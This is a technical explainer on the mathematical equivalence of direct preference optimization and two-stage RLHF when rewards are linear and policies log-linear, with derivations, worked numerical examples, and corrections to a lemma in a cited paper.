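# When Direct Preference Optimization Equals Reward Learning: Linear Rewards and Log-Linear Policies

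## The two routes from preferences to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The standard version has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores answers, to a collection of human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can train the language model on the comparisons themselves, with the kind of loss used to train a yes-or-no classifier. The paper presented this as a more direct way to get the policy that RLHF is meant to produce.

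Whether the two routes lead to the same policy depends on which rewards and policies each method can choose from. The simplest case to study is one where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and so are the language model's log-probabilities, up to normalization. If both use the same features, the two losses are the same function written in different coordinates. Explaining why, and what goes wrong when the features differ, requires writing out both methods in full.

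### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is a complete answer to it. A policy π, such as a language model, gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x). The training data consist of comparisons in which a person sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. By convention, y_w is the response the person picked (the "winner") and y_l is the other.

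Developers collect comparisons because people struggle to give consistent numerical ratings, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and colleagues judged the same four-way choices themselves, on sentiment and summarization, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. So a model of preferences has to predict how often people pick a response, not just which one is better.

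The Bradley–Terry model does this with one number per response, the reward r(x,y). The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt?" Response A gives the steps in a hundred words, response B gives the same steps in three hundred, and response C uses a hundred words to recommend buying a new shirt. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1.1, the model predicts that people pick A over B 75% of the time. It predicts an even split for a gap of zero and 90% for a gap of 2.2.

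### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes a prompt together with a response. Write φ(x,y) for the features that the reward uses. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(x,y) = ωᵀφ(x,y),

where training can change the weights ω but not the features. For the coffee stain, φ might have two entries: 1 if the response gives usable steps and 0 if not, then the length in hundreds of words. That makes A (1, 1), B (1, 3) and C (0, 1). With weights ω = (2, −0.55), so that people like usable steps and dislike length, the rewards are 1.45 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.55 for C. The gap between A and B is the 1.1 from before.

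A log-linear policy uses features in a similar way, but turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θᵀψ(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θᵀψ(x,y′)).

The denominator sums over all responses to the prompt so that the probabilities add up to one. The policy features are written ψ because they need not be the same as the reward features, φ. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO in this setting and allows φ and ψ to have different lengths.

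In a language model, these features come from the network itself rather than being written by hand. Each layer of a transformer computes a vector for each position in the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to build a reward model from these vectors, using a linear layer to map the last layer's vector at the last position to a single number. In the theoretical literature, φ is that vector. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, get φ by removing the last layer of the pre-trained model, and treat it as known and fixed.

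Treating φ as fixed is usually a simplification. Zhu and colleagues note that in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, reward training could change φ as well. But some experiments do match the theory. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) froze all of Llama-3.2-1B except a final linear layer, which it trained as the reward on a feature vector with 2,048 entries, a setup it calls frozen backbone training. The log-linear policy is a different kind of simplification. It scores whole responses at once, while a real language model builds each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

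### The two stages of RLHF

The first stage fits the reward by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model this amounts to minimizing

L_reward(ω) = −E[log σ(ωᵀ(φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)))],

where E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset. Statisticians will recognize logistic regression, with the difference between two feature vectors as the input. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, point out that this loss is convex in the weights, so standard algorithms can solve it.

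The second stage takes the fitted reward r and looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with responses y now drawn from π itself. Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it: it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away.

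The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores mean little on other kinds, so Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward was valid. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

If the search may range over every possible policy, the second stage has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, derive it in a few lines. For one prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into minimizing the average of

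log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

Now define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Let π_r be the policy obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the partition function Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy.

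For the coffee stain, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The optimum then looks like this for two values of β:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steps, short | 1.45 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| B: steps, long | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| C: buy a new shirt | −0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the same result more compactly, as a shift in the reference policy's log-odds between two responses. The shift equals their reward difference divided by β. In the example, the reference log-odds of A against B are log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. At β = 1, the optimum adds the reward difference of 1.1, which raises the log-odds to 0.18 and makes A slightly more likely than B.

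This calculation is easy with three responses but infeasible for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote only 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10¹¹² continuations of each prompt. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They sample responses from the current policy, score them, and gradually adjust the policy.

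### Turning the formula around

DPO comes from reading the same formula in the other direction. Instead of asking which policy is optimal for a given reward, Rafailov and colleagues ask which reward would make a given policy optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The intractable Z(x) is still there. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting the reward of y₂ from the reward of y₁ gives

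r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β log Z(x),

and the two terms in Z(x) cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute for the two responses at hand. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, and replacing the unknown optimum π_r with a trainable policy π_θ, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

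The DPO loss is the first-stage RLHF loss with the explicit reward replaced by the policy's implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). DPO fits this implicit reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, just as RLHF fits an explicit one. It needs no second stage because the policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and the step is larger when the other response currently has the higher implicit reward.

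The derivation does not require the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response more probability than the other one, although Yang and colleagues argue that this is a further, hidden assumption. The condition can fail. At β = 2, the coffee-stain optimum shifts the log-odds by only 0.55, to −0.37, so B remains more likely than A even though three people in four prefer A. But the implicit reward difference at that optimum is 2 × (−0.37 + 0.92) = 1.1, which still corresponds to a 75% preference for A, so DPO has the same target as RLHF there. The example does show that a strong penalty can leave either method with a policy that gives more probability to the response people like less.

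### Prompt-only shifts

Z(x) cancels because predicted preferences depend only on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the coffee-stain prompt, for example, leaves these differences unchanged, so the change could not be detected from any number of comparisons. The same is true of adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone, which we call a prompt-only shift.

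Rafailov and colleagues prove two lemmas about rewards that differ only by a prompt-only shift f(x). The first, described above, is that these rewards produce the same preference distribution. The second is that they have the same optimal policy, because the shift multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for π_r by exp(f(x)/β), and the factors cancel. Comparisons identify the reward only up to a prompt-only shift, but this ambiguity is harmless because the shift does not change the optimal policy.

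If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then among rewards that differ by prompt-only shifts, exactly one is the implicit reward of a policy. DPO therefore picks that one, which is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). In the example at β = 1, log Z(x) is 0.55, so the original rewards of 1.45, 0.35 and −0.55 become implicit rewards of 0.90, −0.20 and −1.10 for the optimal policy, with A and B still 1.1 apart.

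For linear rewards, the ambiguity is in the weights. If, for each prompt, a feature has the same value on every response, it shifts the rewards of those responses equally, so the data can't determine its weight. Theorists usually add a constraint to remove this ambiguity, and Zhu and colleagues and Das and colleagues both require the weights to sum to zero. That constraint is enough when, for instance, there is a single prompt and each response has its own feature.

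### The assumption about the policy class

The formula for π_r is the solution when the search covers every possible policy. Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix as "a general non-parametric policy class". In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) call this the tabular case because the policy amounts to a table with a free entry for the probability of each response to each prompt. A language model, by contrast, has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so it cannot represent most conditional distributions.

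The reward model has its own limits, which may differ from the policy's. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

In the coffee stain example, suppose the policy's only feature is length. A and C are equally long, so every such policy gives them the same probability, and none can match an optimum with 0.49 on A and 0.10 on C. The second stage of RLHF can then find only the best policy within the class, which the formula no longer describes. DPO's loss is still well defined, but DPO can only choose among the implicit rewards that its policies produce. That set may be smaller than, larger than, or just different from the set of rewards available to RLHF's first stage. The original derivation does not cover these cases, so it leaves open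 how much of the equivalence holds when both the reward and the policy come from restricted classes.

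## Why the two losses are the same function

Fitting a reward and then optimizing the policy against it produces the same policy as running DPO in the restricted case where the reward and the policy use the same features (φ = ψ) and the reference policy is also log-linear in those features, with parameter θ₀. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds for any dataset with a unique best fit.

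### The implicit reward is linear

For a log-linear policy, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features minus a normalizing term:

log π_θ(y|x) = θᵀψ(x,y) − log S_θ(x), where S_θ(x) = Σ_y′ exp(θᵀψ(x,y′)).

The reference policy has the same form, with θ₀ in place of θ. Subtracting its log-probability and multiplying by β gives the implicit reward:

β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β(θ − θ₀)ᵀψ(x,y) − β log(S_θ(x)/S_θ₀(x)).

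The term β(θ − θ₀)ᵀψ(x,y) is a linear reward with weights β(θ − θ₀). The rest depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels whenever people compare two responses to the same prompt.

Every θ gives a set of reward weights ω, and every ω comes from exactly one θ, which is θ₀ + ω/β. The implicit rewards available to DPO are therefore the same as the linear rewards available to RLHF's first stage, apart from shifts that depend only on the prompt.

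### One loss in two sets of coordinates

The DPO loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between the winner and the loser. Once the shift cancels, the loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β(θ − θ₀)ᵀ(ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l)))].

The reward loss with the same features is

L_reward(ω) = −E[log σ(ωᵀ(ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l)))].

These are the same expression, with β(θ − θ₀) in one where the other has ω. In other words,

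L_DPO(θ) = L_reward(β(θ − θ₀)).

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as a change of variables from rewards to policies. Here the change is ω = β(θ − θ₀), which moves the zero point and rescales the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The same model therefore has the lowest loss in both coordinates.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the DPO loss in θ is β times the gradient of the reward loss in ω. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies the gradient of a pair's implicit reward difference with respect to the policy's parameters. For a general policy, this gradient changes during training, and the DPO loss can have several minima. For a log-linear policy, it is the constant vector β(ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l)), so the DPO loss is convex, like that of logistic regression.

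Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use this change of variables to treat RLHF and DPO together. They study labels that a privacy mechanism has flipped at random or that an adversary has tampered with. Since both methods reduce to logistic regression on the same feature differences, one corrected loss can serve for both. For DPO, they estimate β(θ − θ₀), then divide by β and add θ₀ to recover the policy. They use the estimation error to bound how far each method's final policy can fall short in expected reward. The two policies can differ even when the estimates match, because the version of RLHF they analyze picks its policy without the KL penalty.

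### From the fitted reward back to the policy

Equal losses are only half of the argument, because RLHF still has to turn its reward into a policy. Let ω̂ be the weights that minimize the reward loss. The optimal policy for that reward multiplies each reference probability by exp(ω̂ᵀψ(x,y)/β) and renormalizes. Since the reference probability is itself proportional to exp(θ₀ᵀψ(x,y)), the result is proportional to

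exp(θ₀ᵀψ(x,y)) · exp(ω̂ᵀψ(x,y)/β) = exp((θ₀ + ω̂/β)ᵀψ(x,y)).

This is the log-linear policy with parameter θ₀ + ω̂/β. The DPO loss is lowest when β(θ − θ₀) = ω̂, which gives θ = θ₀ + ω̂/β, so the two policies are the same.

The formula for the optimal policy assumes a search over every possible policy. The calculation also shows that, with shared features, this optimal policy is log-linear, so a search over only log-linear policies will find it too.

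In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version for any matching reward and policy classes. They treat each stage of RLHF as a projection, meaning a search for the closest member of a class. Fitting the reward projects the data onto the reward class. Optimizing the policy then projects the reward's optimal policy onto the policy class. If that optimal policy is already in the policy class, the second projection doesn't change it, so fitting a reward model first gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the data.

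The theorem for training with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that fit the data best out of all possible policies. This assumption is unnecessary for log-linear policies. Multiplying two of them and renormalizing adds their parameters, so combining a log-linear policy with a log-linear reference gives another policy in the class.

### A worked example

An example with one prompt, three responses and one feature is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the prompt asks two questions. Response A answers neither, B answers one and C answers both. The feature is the number of questions answered, so its value is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

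People compare A with B 40 times and pick B 30 times. They also compare B with C 40 times and pick C 30 times. Nobody compares A with C.

Start with two-stage RLHF. The rewards are 0, ω and 2ω, so in every comparison the response that answers more questions leads by ω. It wins 60 of the 80 comparisons, which makes the loss

L_reward(ω) = −¾ log σ(ω) − ¼ log σ(−ω).

The slope of this function is σ(ω) − ¾, which is zero at ω̂ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The rewards are then 0, ln 3 and 2 ln 3.

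The second stage uses β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy. Dividing the rewards by 0.5 doubles them, so the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 9 and 81. Since the reference probabilities are equal, normalizing these multipliers gives the optimal policy, (1, 9, 81)/91, which assigns C about 89% of the probability.

Now take the DPO route. A log-linear policy gives the three responses probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), and the uniform reference has θ₀ = 0. The implicit reward difference between neighboring responses is 0.5θ, so the loss is

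L_DPO(θ) = −¾ log σ(0.5θ) − ¼ log σ(−0.5θ).

The loss is lowest when 0.5θ = ln 3, so θ = 2 ln 3 = ln 9. The probabilities are then proportional to 1, 9 and 81, as before.

A less helpful reference policy changes the result equally for both routes. Suppose the language model's initial distribution favors answering as little as possible, with probabilities (9, 3, 1)/13. Each additional answer divides the probability by three, so θ₀ = −ln 3.

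RLHF's first stage doesn't use the reference policy, so ω̂ is still ln 3 and the multipliers are still 1, 9 and 81. Multiplying 9, 3 and 1 by these gives 9, 27 and 81, which normalize to (1, 3, 9)/13. In DPO, the implicit reward difference between neighbors is now 0.5(θ + ln 3). Setting it equal to ln 3 gives θ = ln 3, so the probabilities are again (1, 3, 9)/13.

The two losses also agree away from the minimum. Each row below shows one setting of the reward weight, the corresponding DPO parameters, and the loss they share.

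| Reward weight ω | DPO parameter θ, uniform reference | DPO parameter θ, reference (9, 3, 1)/13 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −ln 3 | 0.693 |
| ln 2 | ln 4 | ln(4/3) | 0.579 |
| ln 3 | ln 9 | ln 3 | 0.562 |
| ln 9 | ln 81 | ln 27 | 0.655 |

DPO usually begins at the top row, where the policy equals the reference. The implicit reward is then zero everywhere, so the loss is ln 2, the same as for a reward model that gives every response the same score.

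The example also reveals a slip in Nika and colleagues' paper. They write both losses as logistic regressions, as above, but their DPO formula subtracts the reference policy's log-odds without multiplying them by β. With the reference (9, 3, 1)/13, their formula would set 0.5θ + ln 3 equal to ln 3, giving θ = 0 and a uniform policy, whereas RLHF gives (1, 3, 9)/13. β has to multiply both log-ratios, as it does in the original DPO loss.

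### No true reward required

The two losses are equal on each comparison, so their averages over a dataset of any size are also equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the labels were produced, so this holds even if they were chosen at random.

The two losses are the same function even if the preferences don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people also compare A with C 40 times and pick A 30 times, perhaps because C's double answer is hard to read. Then B usually beats A, C usually beats B, and A usually beats C. No reward can produce this cycle, since each response would have to score higher than the one it beats.

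Both routes still have a best fit, ω̂ = 0, though it summarizes people's choices poorly. In the 80 comparisons between neighbors, the fuller answer wins 20 more times than in an even split, which pushes the weight up. In the 40 comparisons of A with C, it wins 10 fewer times than in an even split, but each comparison counts double because the features differ by 2, so these push the weight down equally. With all rewards equal, RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged, and DPO reaches the same policy because its loss is lowest at θ = θ₀.

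Real preference data may not fit any single reward, because it pools choices from people with different preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers this case. Even then, substituting the implicit reward into the DPO loss gives exactly the likelihood that RLHF uses to fit its reward. The resulting policies agree as long as both methods use the same penalty strength.

The true reward need not be linear either. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same regularized value (expected true reward minus β times the KL divergence) whenever the reward class equals the implicit reward class, even if the true reward lies outside that class and its optimal policy lies outside the policy class. Both methods maximize the same likelihood over the same set of rewards, so they select the same reward, and each returns the best available policy for that reward. Shi and colleagues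 state the result for unlimited data, but the argument also holds for a finite set of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption that the RLHF optimum ranks responses as people do. They turn this assumption into a theorem, under which RLHF and DPO optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the reference log-odds of each preferred response exceed −1/β times its reward advantage.

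We can test this claim on the running example, using the reference policy that favors A more strongly, (81, 9, 1)/91, with β = 1. Its log-odds of B against A are −ln 9, or −2.20, well below the required −1.10, so the theorem predicts that the two methods will give different policies. In RLHF, the multipliers 1, 3 and 9 turn 81, 9 and 1 into 81, 27 and 9, which normalize to (9, 3, 1)/13. In DPO, the implicit reward difference is θ + ln 9. Setting it to ln 3 gives θ = −ln 3, and the policy is also (9, 3, 1)/13.

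So the condition fails, but the policies are still identical. Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's gradient can fade while the policy still ranks responses incorrectly, leaving training stuck. In this example, the RLHF optimum itself ranks them incorrectly. Because the loss is convex, its gradient is zero only at that optimum, so a DPO run that stops where the gradient is zero has reached the same policy as RLHF.

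### What DPO saves

DPO saves computation because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It only computes the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, under the current policy and the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey, describes DPO as substantially simpler to implement.

This advantage nearly disappears in the setting where the equivalence is exact. If developers knew that the reward and the policy used the same features, they could carry out RLHF's second stage by adding ω̂/β to θ₀, without sampling or reinforcement learning. DPO saves a great deal of work in large language models because they have no such shortcut.

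DPO needs as much data as RLHF. With d features, RLHF estimates d reward weights and DPO estimates d policy parameters, from the same comparisons and with the same loss. Chance variation in the labels therefore affects both methods equally. If the fuller answer had won 28 of 40 comparisons in each pair instead of 30, the fitted weight would fall from 1.10 to 0.85. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the probability of C would then fall from 89% to 82%, whether or not developers fit a reward first.

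Swamy and colleagues reach the same conclusion using information theory. Passing data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences, and neither this step nor sampling more responses from the policy can add any. With shared features, the reward model loses nothing that DPO would have kept, because θ and ω determine each other.

Shi and colleagues conclude in a brief remark that "there is no difference in sample complexity" between the two methods in what they call the linear bandit model, meaning that both need the same number of comparisons to reach a given accuracy. In this model, the reward is βθᵀψ(y) and the policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(θᵀψ(y)). Because the reward weights are already divided by β and the policy's parameter is measured from the reference, both methods estimate the same θ without a change of variables. Published error bounds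 for the two methods can still look quite different because of how theorists derive them.

To get more out of a fixed number of labels, developers have to choose better comparisons. Han and colleagues simulated this with a linear true reward and a log-linear reference policy that shared 12 features, using 200 prompts with 16 responses each. They calculated which pairs would give the most precise estimates of the parameters that matter for the final policy, had simulated labelers compare those pairs, and trained with DPO. They then measured how far the trained policy's regularized value fell short of the best possible. On average, the shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier method for choosing comparisons, and 58–61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another earlier method. They trained only with DPO, but two-stage RLHF would benefit just as much because it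 would produce the same policy from the same labels.

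## Which features count as shared

The proof that both routes give the same policy assumes φ = ψ, but the two feature lists don't have to be identical. DPO's implicit reward class is the set of all implicit rewards its policies can produce. If this class equals the set of all linear rewards ωᵀφ(x,y), up to prompt-only shifts, both routes fit the same rewards with the same loss. Feature lists can meet this condition even if they look quite different, but having the same length doesn't guarantee that they do.

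Gopalan and colleagues describe the implicit rewards of a policy class with d parameters as a d-dimensional manifold, a surface that may be curved, in the space of all rewards. When the policy and the reference are both log-linear in ψ, this surface is the set of rewards linear in ψ, up to shifts that depend only on the prompt. We then only have to compare the rewards that φ and ψ can produce.

### Different features, same rewards

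Suppose that φ(x,y) = Mψ(x,y) + g(x), where M is an invertible matrix and g(x) is any vector that depends on the prompt alone. Then

ωᵀφ(x,y) = (Mᵀω)ᵀψ(x,y) + ωᵀg(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so weights ω on φ are equivalent to weights Mᵀω on ψ. Because M is invertible, every set of weights on ψ corresponds to exactly one set on φ. The two routes therefore still agree, and the change of variables becomes θ = θ₀ + Mᵀω/β.

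In the coffee-stain example, the reward features were whether a response gives usable steps and its length in hundreds of words. Suppose the policy features are instead the number of words of useful instructions and the number of words of filler, both in hundreds. Response A is (1, 0), B is (1, 2) and C is (0, 1). For these responses, the first count equals the usable-steps feature, and the two counts add up to the length. M therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the reward weights (2, −0.55) become (1.45, −0.55). The rewards are still 1.45 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.55 for C.

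The shift g(x) can vary between prompts. For example, developers could measure a response's length relative to the average for its prompt without changing either route's policy. But M has to be the same for every prompt. Suppose the reward feature is the number of questions a response answers, and the policy feature is the fraction it answers. To match a reward of ω per question answered, the fraction needs a weight of 2ω on a prompt with two questions and 4ω on a prompt with four, so no single weight works for both prompts.

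### Why counting features is not enough

Two one-dimensional features can produce different rewards. In the earlier prompt with two questions, response A answers neither, B answers one and C answers both. The reward feature is the number of questions answered, with values (0, 1, 2) for A, B and C. The policy feature here is 1 if a response answers both questions and 0 otherwise, with values (0, 0, 1).

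The data are the same as before: B beats A in 30 of 40 comparisons, and C beats B in 30 of 40. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the results are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, searching all policies | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| RLHF, searching log-linear policies in ψ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| DPO with log-linear policies in ψ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

RLHF's first stage gives A, B and C rewards of 0, ln 3 and 2 ln 3. A log-linear policy in ψ has to give A and B equal probability, so only their average reward, ½ ln 3, matters. C's reward exceeds that average by 1.5 ln 3, and dividing by β = 0.5 gives θ = ln 27. In DPO, A and B always have the same implicit reward, so comparisons between them don't affect θ, and the comparisons between B and C give 0.5θ = ln 3, or θ = ln 9. Both methods train a one-parameter policy on the same data, but the resulting policies differ.

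The number of features doesn't have to match either. Shi and colleagues build several counterexamples from three responses with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The two features add up to 1 on every response, so raising both weights by the same amount adds that amount to every reward, which is a prompt-only shift. A single feature with values ½, −½ and 0 therefore produces the same rewards as the original two, up to such shifts.

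A more reliable check compares matrix ranks. For each prompt, it subtracts the features of one chosen response from those of every response to that prompt, which removes all prompt-only shifts. The resulting reward features form one matrix and the policy features another, with a row for each feature and a column for each prompt-response pair. The features produce the same rewards exactly when these two matrices and the matrix made by stacking one on top of the other all have the same rank. In the example, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1) each have rank 1, but the stacked matrix has rank 2, so the features do not produce the same rewards.

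This check has to include every response the policy can give, even those that people never compared. Suppose people compared only A with B. The count (0, 1, 2) would then give the same losses as a feature with values (0, 1, 1), which records whether a response answers anything. But only the count can give C a higher reward than B.

### What Nika and colleagues' lemma establishes

In Lemma 4.1, Nika and colleagues give a condition for features of different lengths. In its intended form, the lemma assumes that the true reward is linear in φ, that the reference policy is log-linear in ψ, and that ψ can produce every reward that φ can. Under these assumptions, the policy with the highest regularized value among all policies is log-linear in ψ, and the true reward equals that policy's implicit reward plus a shift that depends only on the prompt.

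The lemma shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that RLHF and DPO will find the same one from a given dataset. If ψ can represent more reward functions than φ, DPO may fit patterns in the labels that RLHF's reward model cannot.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, DPO recovers the true reward if its implicit reward class contains that reward. DPO then produces the same policy as RLHF, provided that RLHF's reward model also recovers the true reward. The two methods agree on every dataset with a unique best fit only under the stronger condition that their reward classes are equal.

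The printed lemma also has a slip in its condition on the features. It requires the column space of the reward feature matrix Φ to lie inside that of the policy feature matrix Ψ. In both matrices, each row is a feature and each column is a prompt-response pair. The rewards the features can produce are weighted sums of the rows, so the condition should compare row spaces.

Comparing column spaces doesn't show whether φ and ψ share features. If φ and ψ have different lengths, so do the vectors in their column spaces, and neither space can lie inside the other. If the lengths are equal and neither list has a redundant feature, the column spaces are identical and the condition always holds. In the example above, Φ = (0, 1, 2) and Ψ = (0, 0, 1) both have the whole real line as their column space, but the optimal policy, (1, 9, 81)/91, gives A and B different probabilities, which no log-linear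 policy in ψ can do. Nika and colleagues require rewards between 0 and 1, but the same problem arises with rewards of 0, ½ and 1.

The proof in their appendix does depend on row spaces. It looks for a policy parameter θ* that solves

Ψᵀ(θ* − θ₀) = Φᵀω*,

where ω* holds the true reward weights. The right-hand side lists the reward of every response. The left-hand side can equal any vector in the row space of Ψ and nothing else. A solution therefore exists for every choice of ω* exactly when the row space of Φ lies inside that of Ψ.

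The equation also leaves out a factor of 1/β on the right-hand side. This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, but it does change the solution's size, and the paper limits how large policy parameters can be. If both routes use the number of questions answered as their feature and the reference is uniform, θ* is (ln 3)/β, or about 2.2 at β = 0.5 and 22 at β = 0.05. With a small enough β, the optimal policy can fall outside the allowed class even when the features are identical.

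Even the corrected condition is stricter than necessary, because it doesn't allow for shifts that depend only on the prompt. For example, the number of questions left unanswered, (2, 1, 0), is not a multiple of the number answered, (0, 1, 2), but it equals 2 minus that number, so the two features lead to the same policies. Adding a row to Ψ for each prompt, with 1 for responses to that prompt and 0 elsewhere, makes the condition allow for these shifts.

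The appendix version of the lemma and the section of the paper where the lemma appears both assume that the optimal policy is log-linear, which is the main thing the lemma is supposed to prove. If the lemma is stated in terms of row spaces and allows for shifts that depend only on the prompt, the proof works without this assumption, as long as the policy parameters are unbounded.

### When the reference policy is outside the class

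So far, the reference policy has been log-linear in ψ. If it isn't, the two routes can disagree even when φ and ψ are identical. The implicit reward difference between the winner and the loser becomes

βθᵀ(ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Training can change the first term but not the second, which statisticians call an offset. DPO is still a logistic regression with a convex loss. Nika and colleagues describe this as a regression with one extra dimension for the offset, but the offset's coefficient is fixed, so it adds no parameter to estimate.

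RLHF's first stage has no such offset. Its second stage multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(ω̂ᵀψ/β), and the resulting policy is not log-linear in ψ because the reference policy isn't.

Suppose that both routes use the number of questions answered, (0, 1, 2), and that the reference policy prefers to answer exactly one, with probabilities (1, 3, 1)/5. No log-linear policy in this feature can make B more likely than both A and C. With the same comparisons as before and β = 0.5, the results are:

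| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, searching all policies | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RLHF, searching log-linear policies | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| DPO with log-linear policies | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Every linear reward has the same gap from A to B as from B to C. DPO's implicit rewards have gaps of 0.5(θ − ln 3) and 0.5(θ + ln 3), which differ by ln 3. No reward therefore belongs to both sets, even though both use the same feature. A gap of ln 3, or 1.10, in both places fits the comparisons best, but DPO's best fit has gaps of 0.63 and 1.72.

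We can fix this by building the reference into the policy class:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θᵀψ(x,y)).

These policies are called exponential tilts of the reference, and Shi and colleagues use them in their linear model. The class now includes the reference, at θ = 0. The reference cancels out of the implicit reward, leaving βθᵀψ plus a shift that depends only on the prompt. In the example, DPO then gives θ = ln 9 and the policy (1, 27, 81)/109, which is the RLHF result in the first row of the table.

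In practice, the reference usually belongs to the policy class, because it is the model that DPO starts training from. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) also tested two more capable models as references. They improved the results only when they were compatible with the model being trained, which probably depends on similar architectures or pretraining data. A separate reference model may have log-odds that the trained model cannot reproduce, and then the equivalence proof no longer applies. However, the experiments measured how well the trained models followed instructions, not whether RLHF would have produced the same policies.

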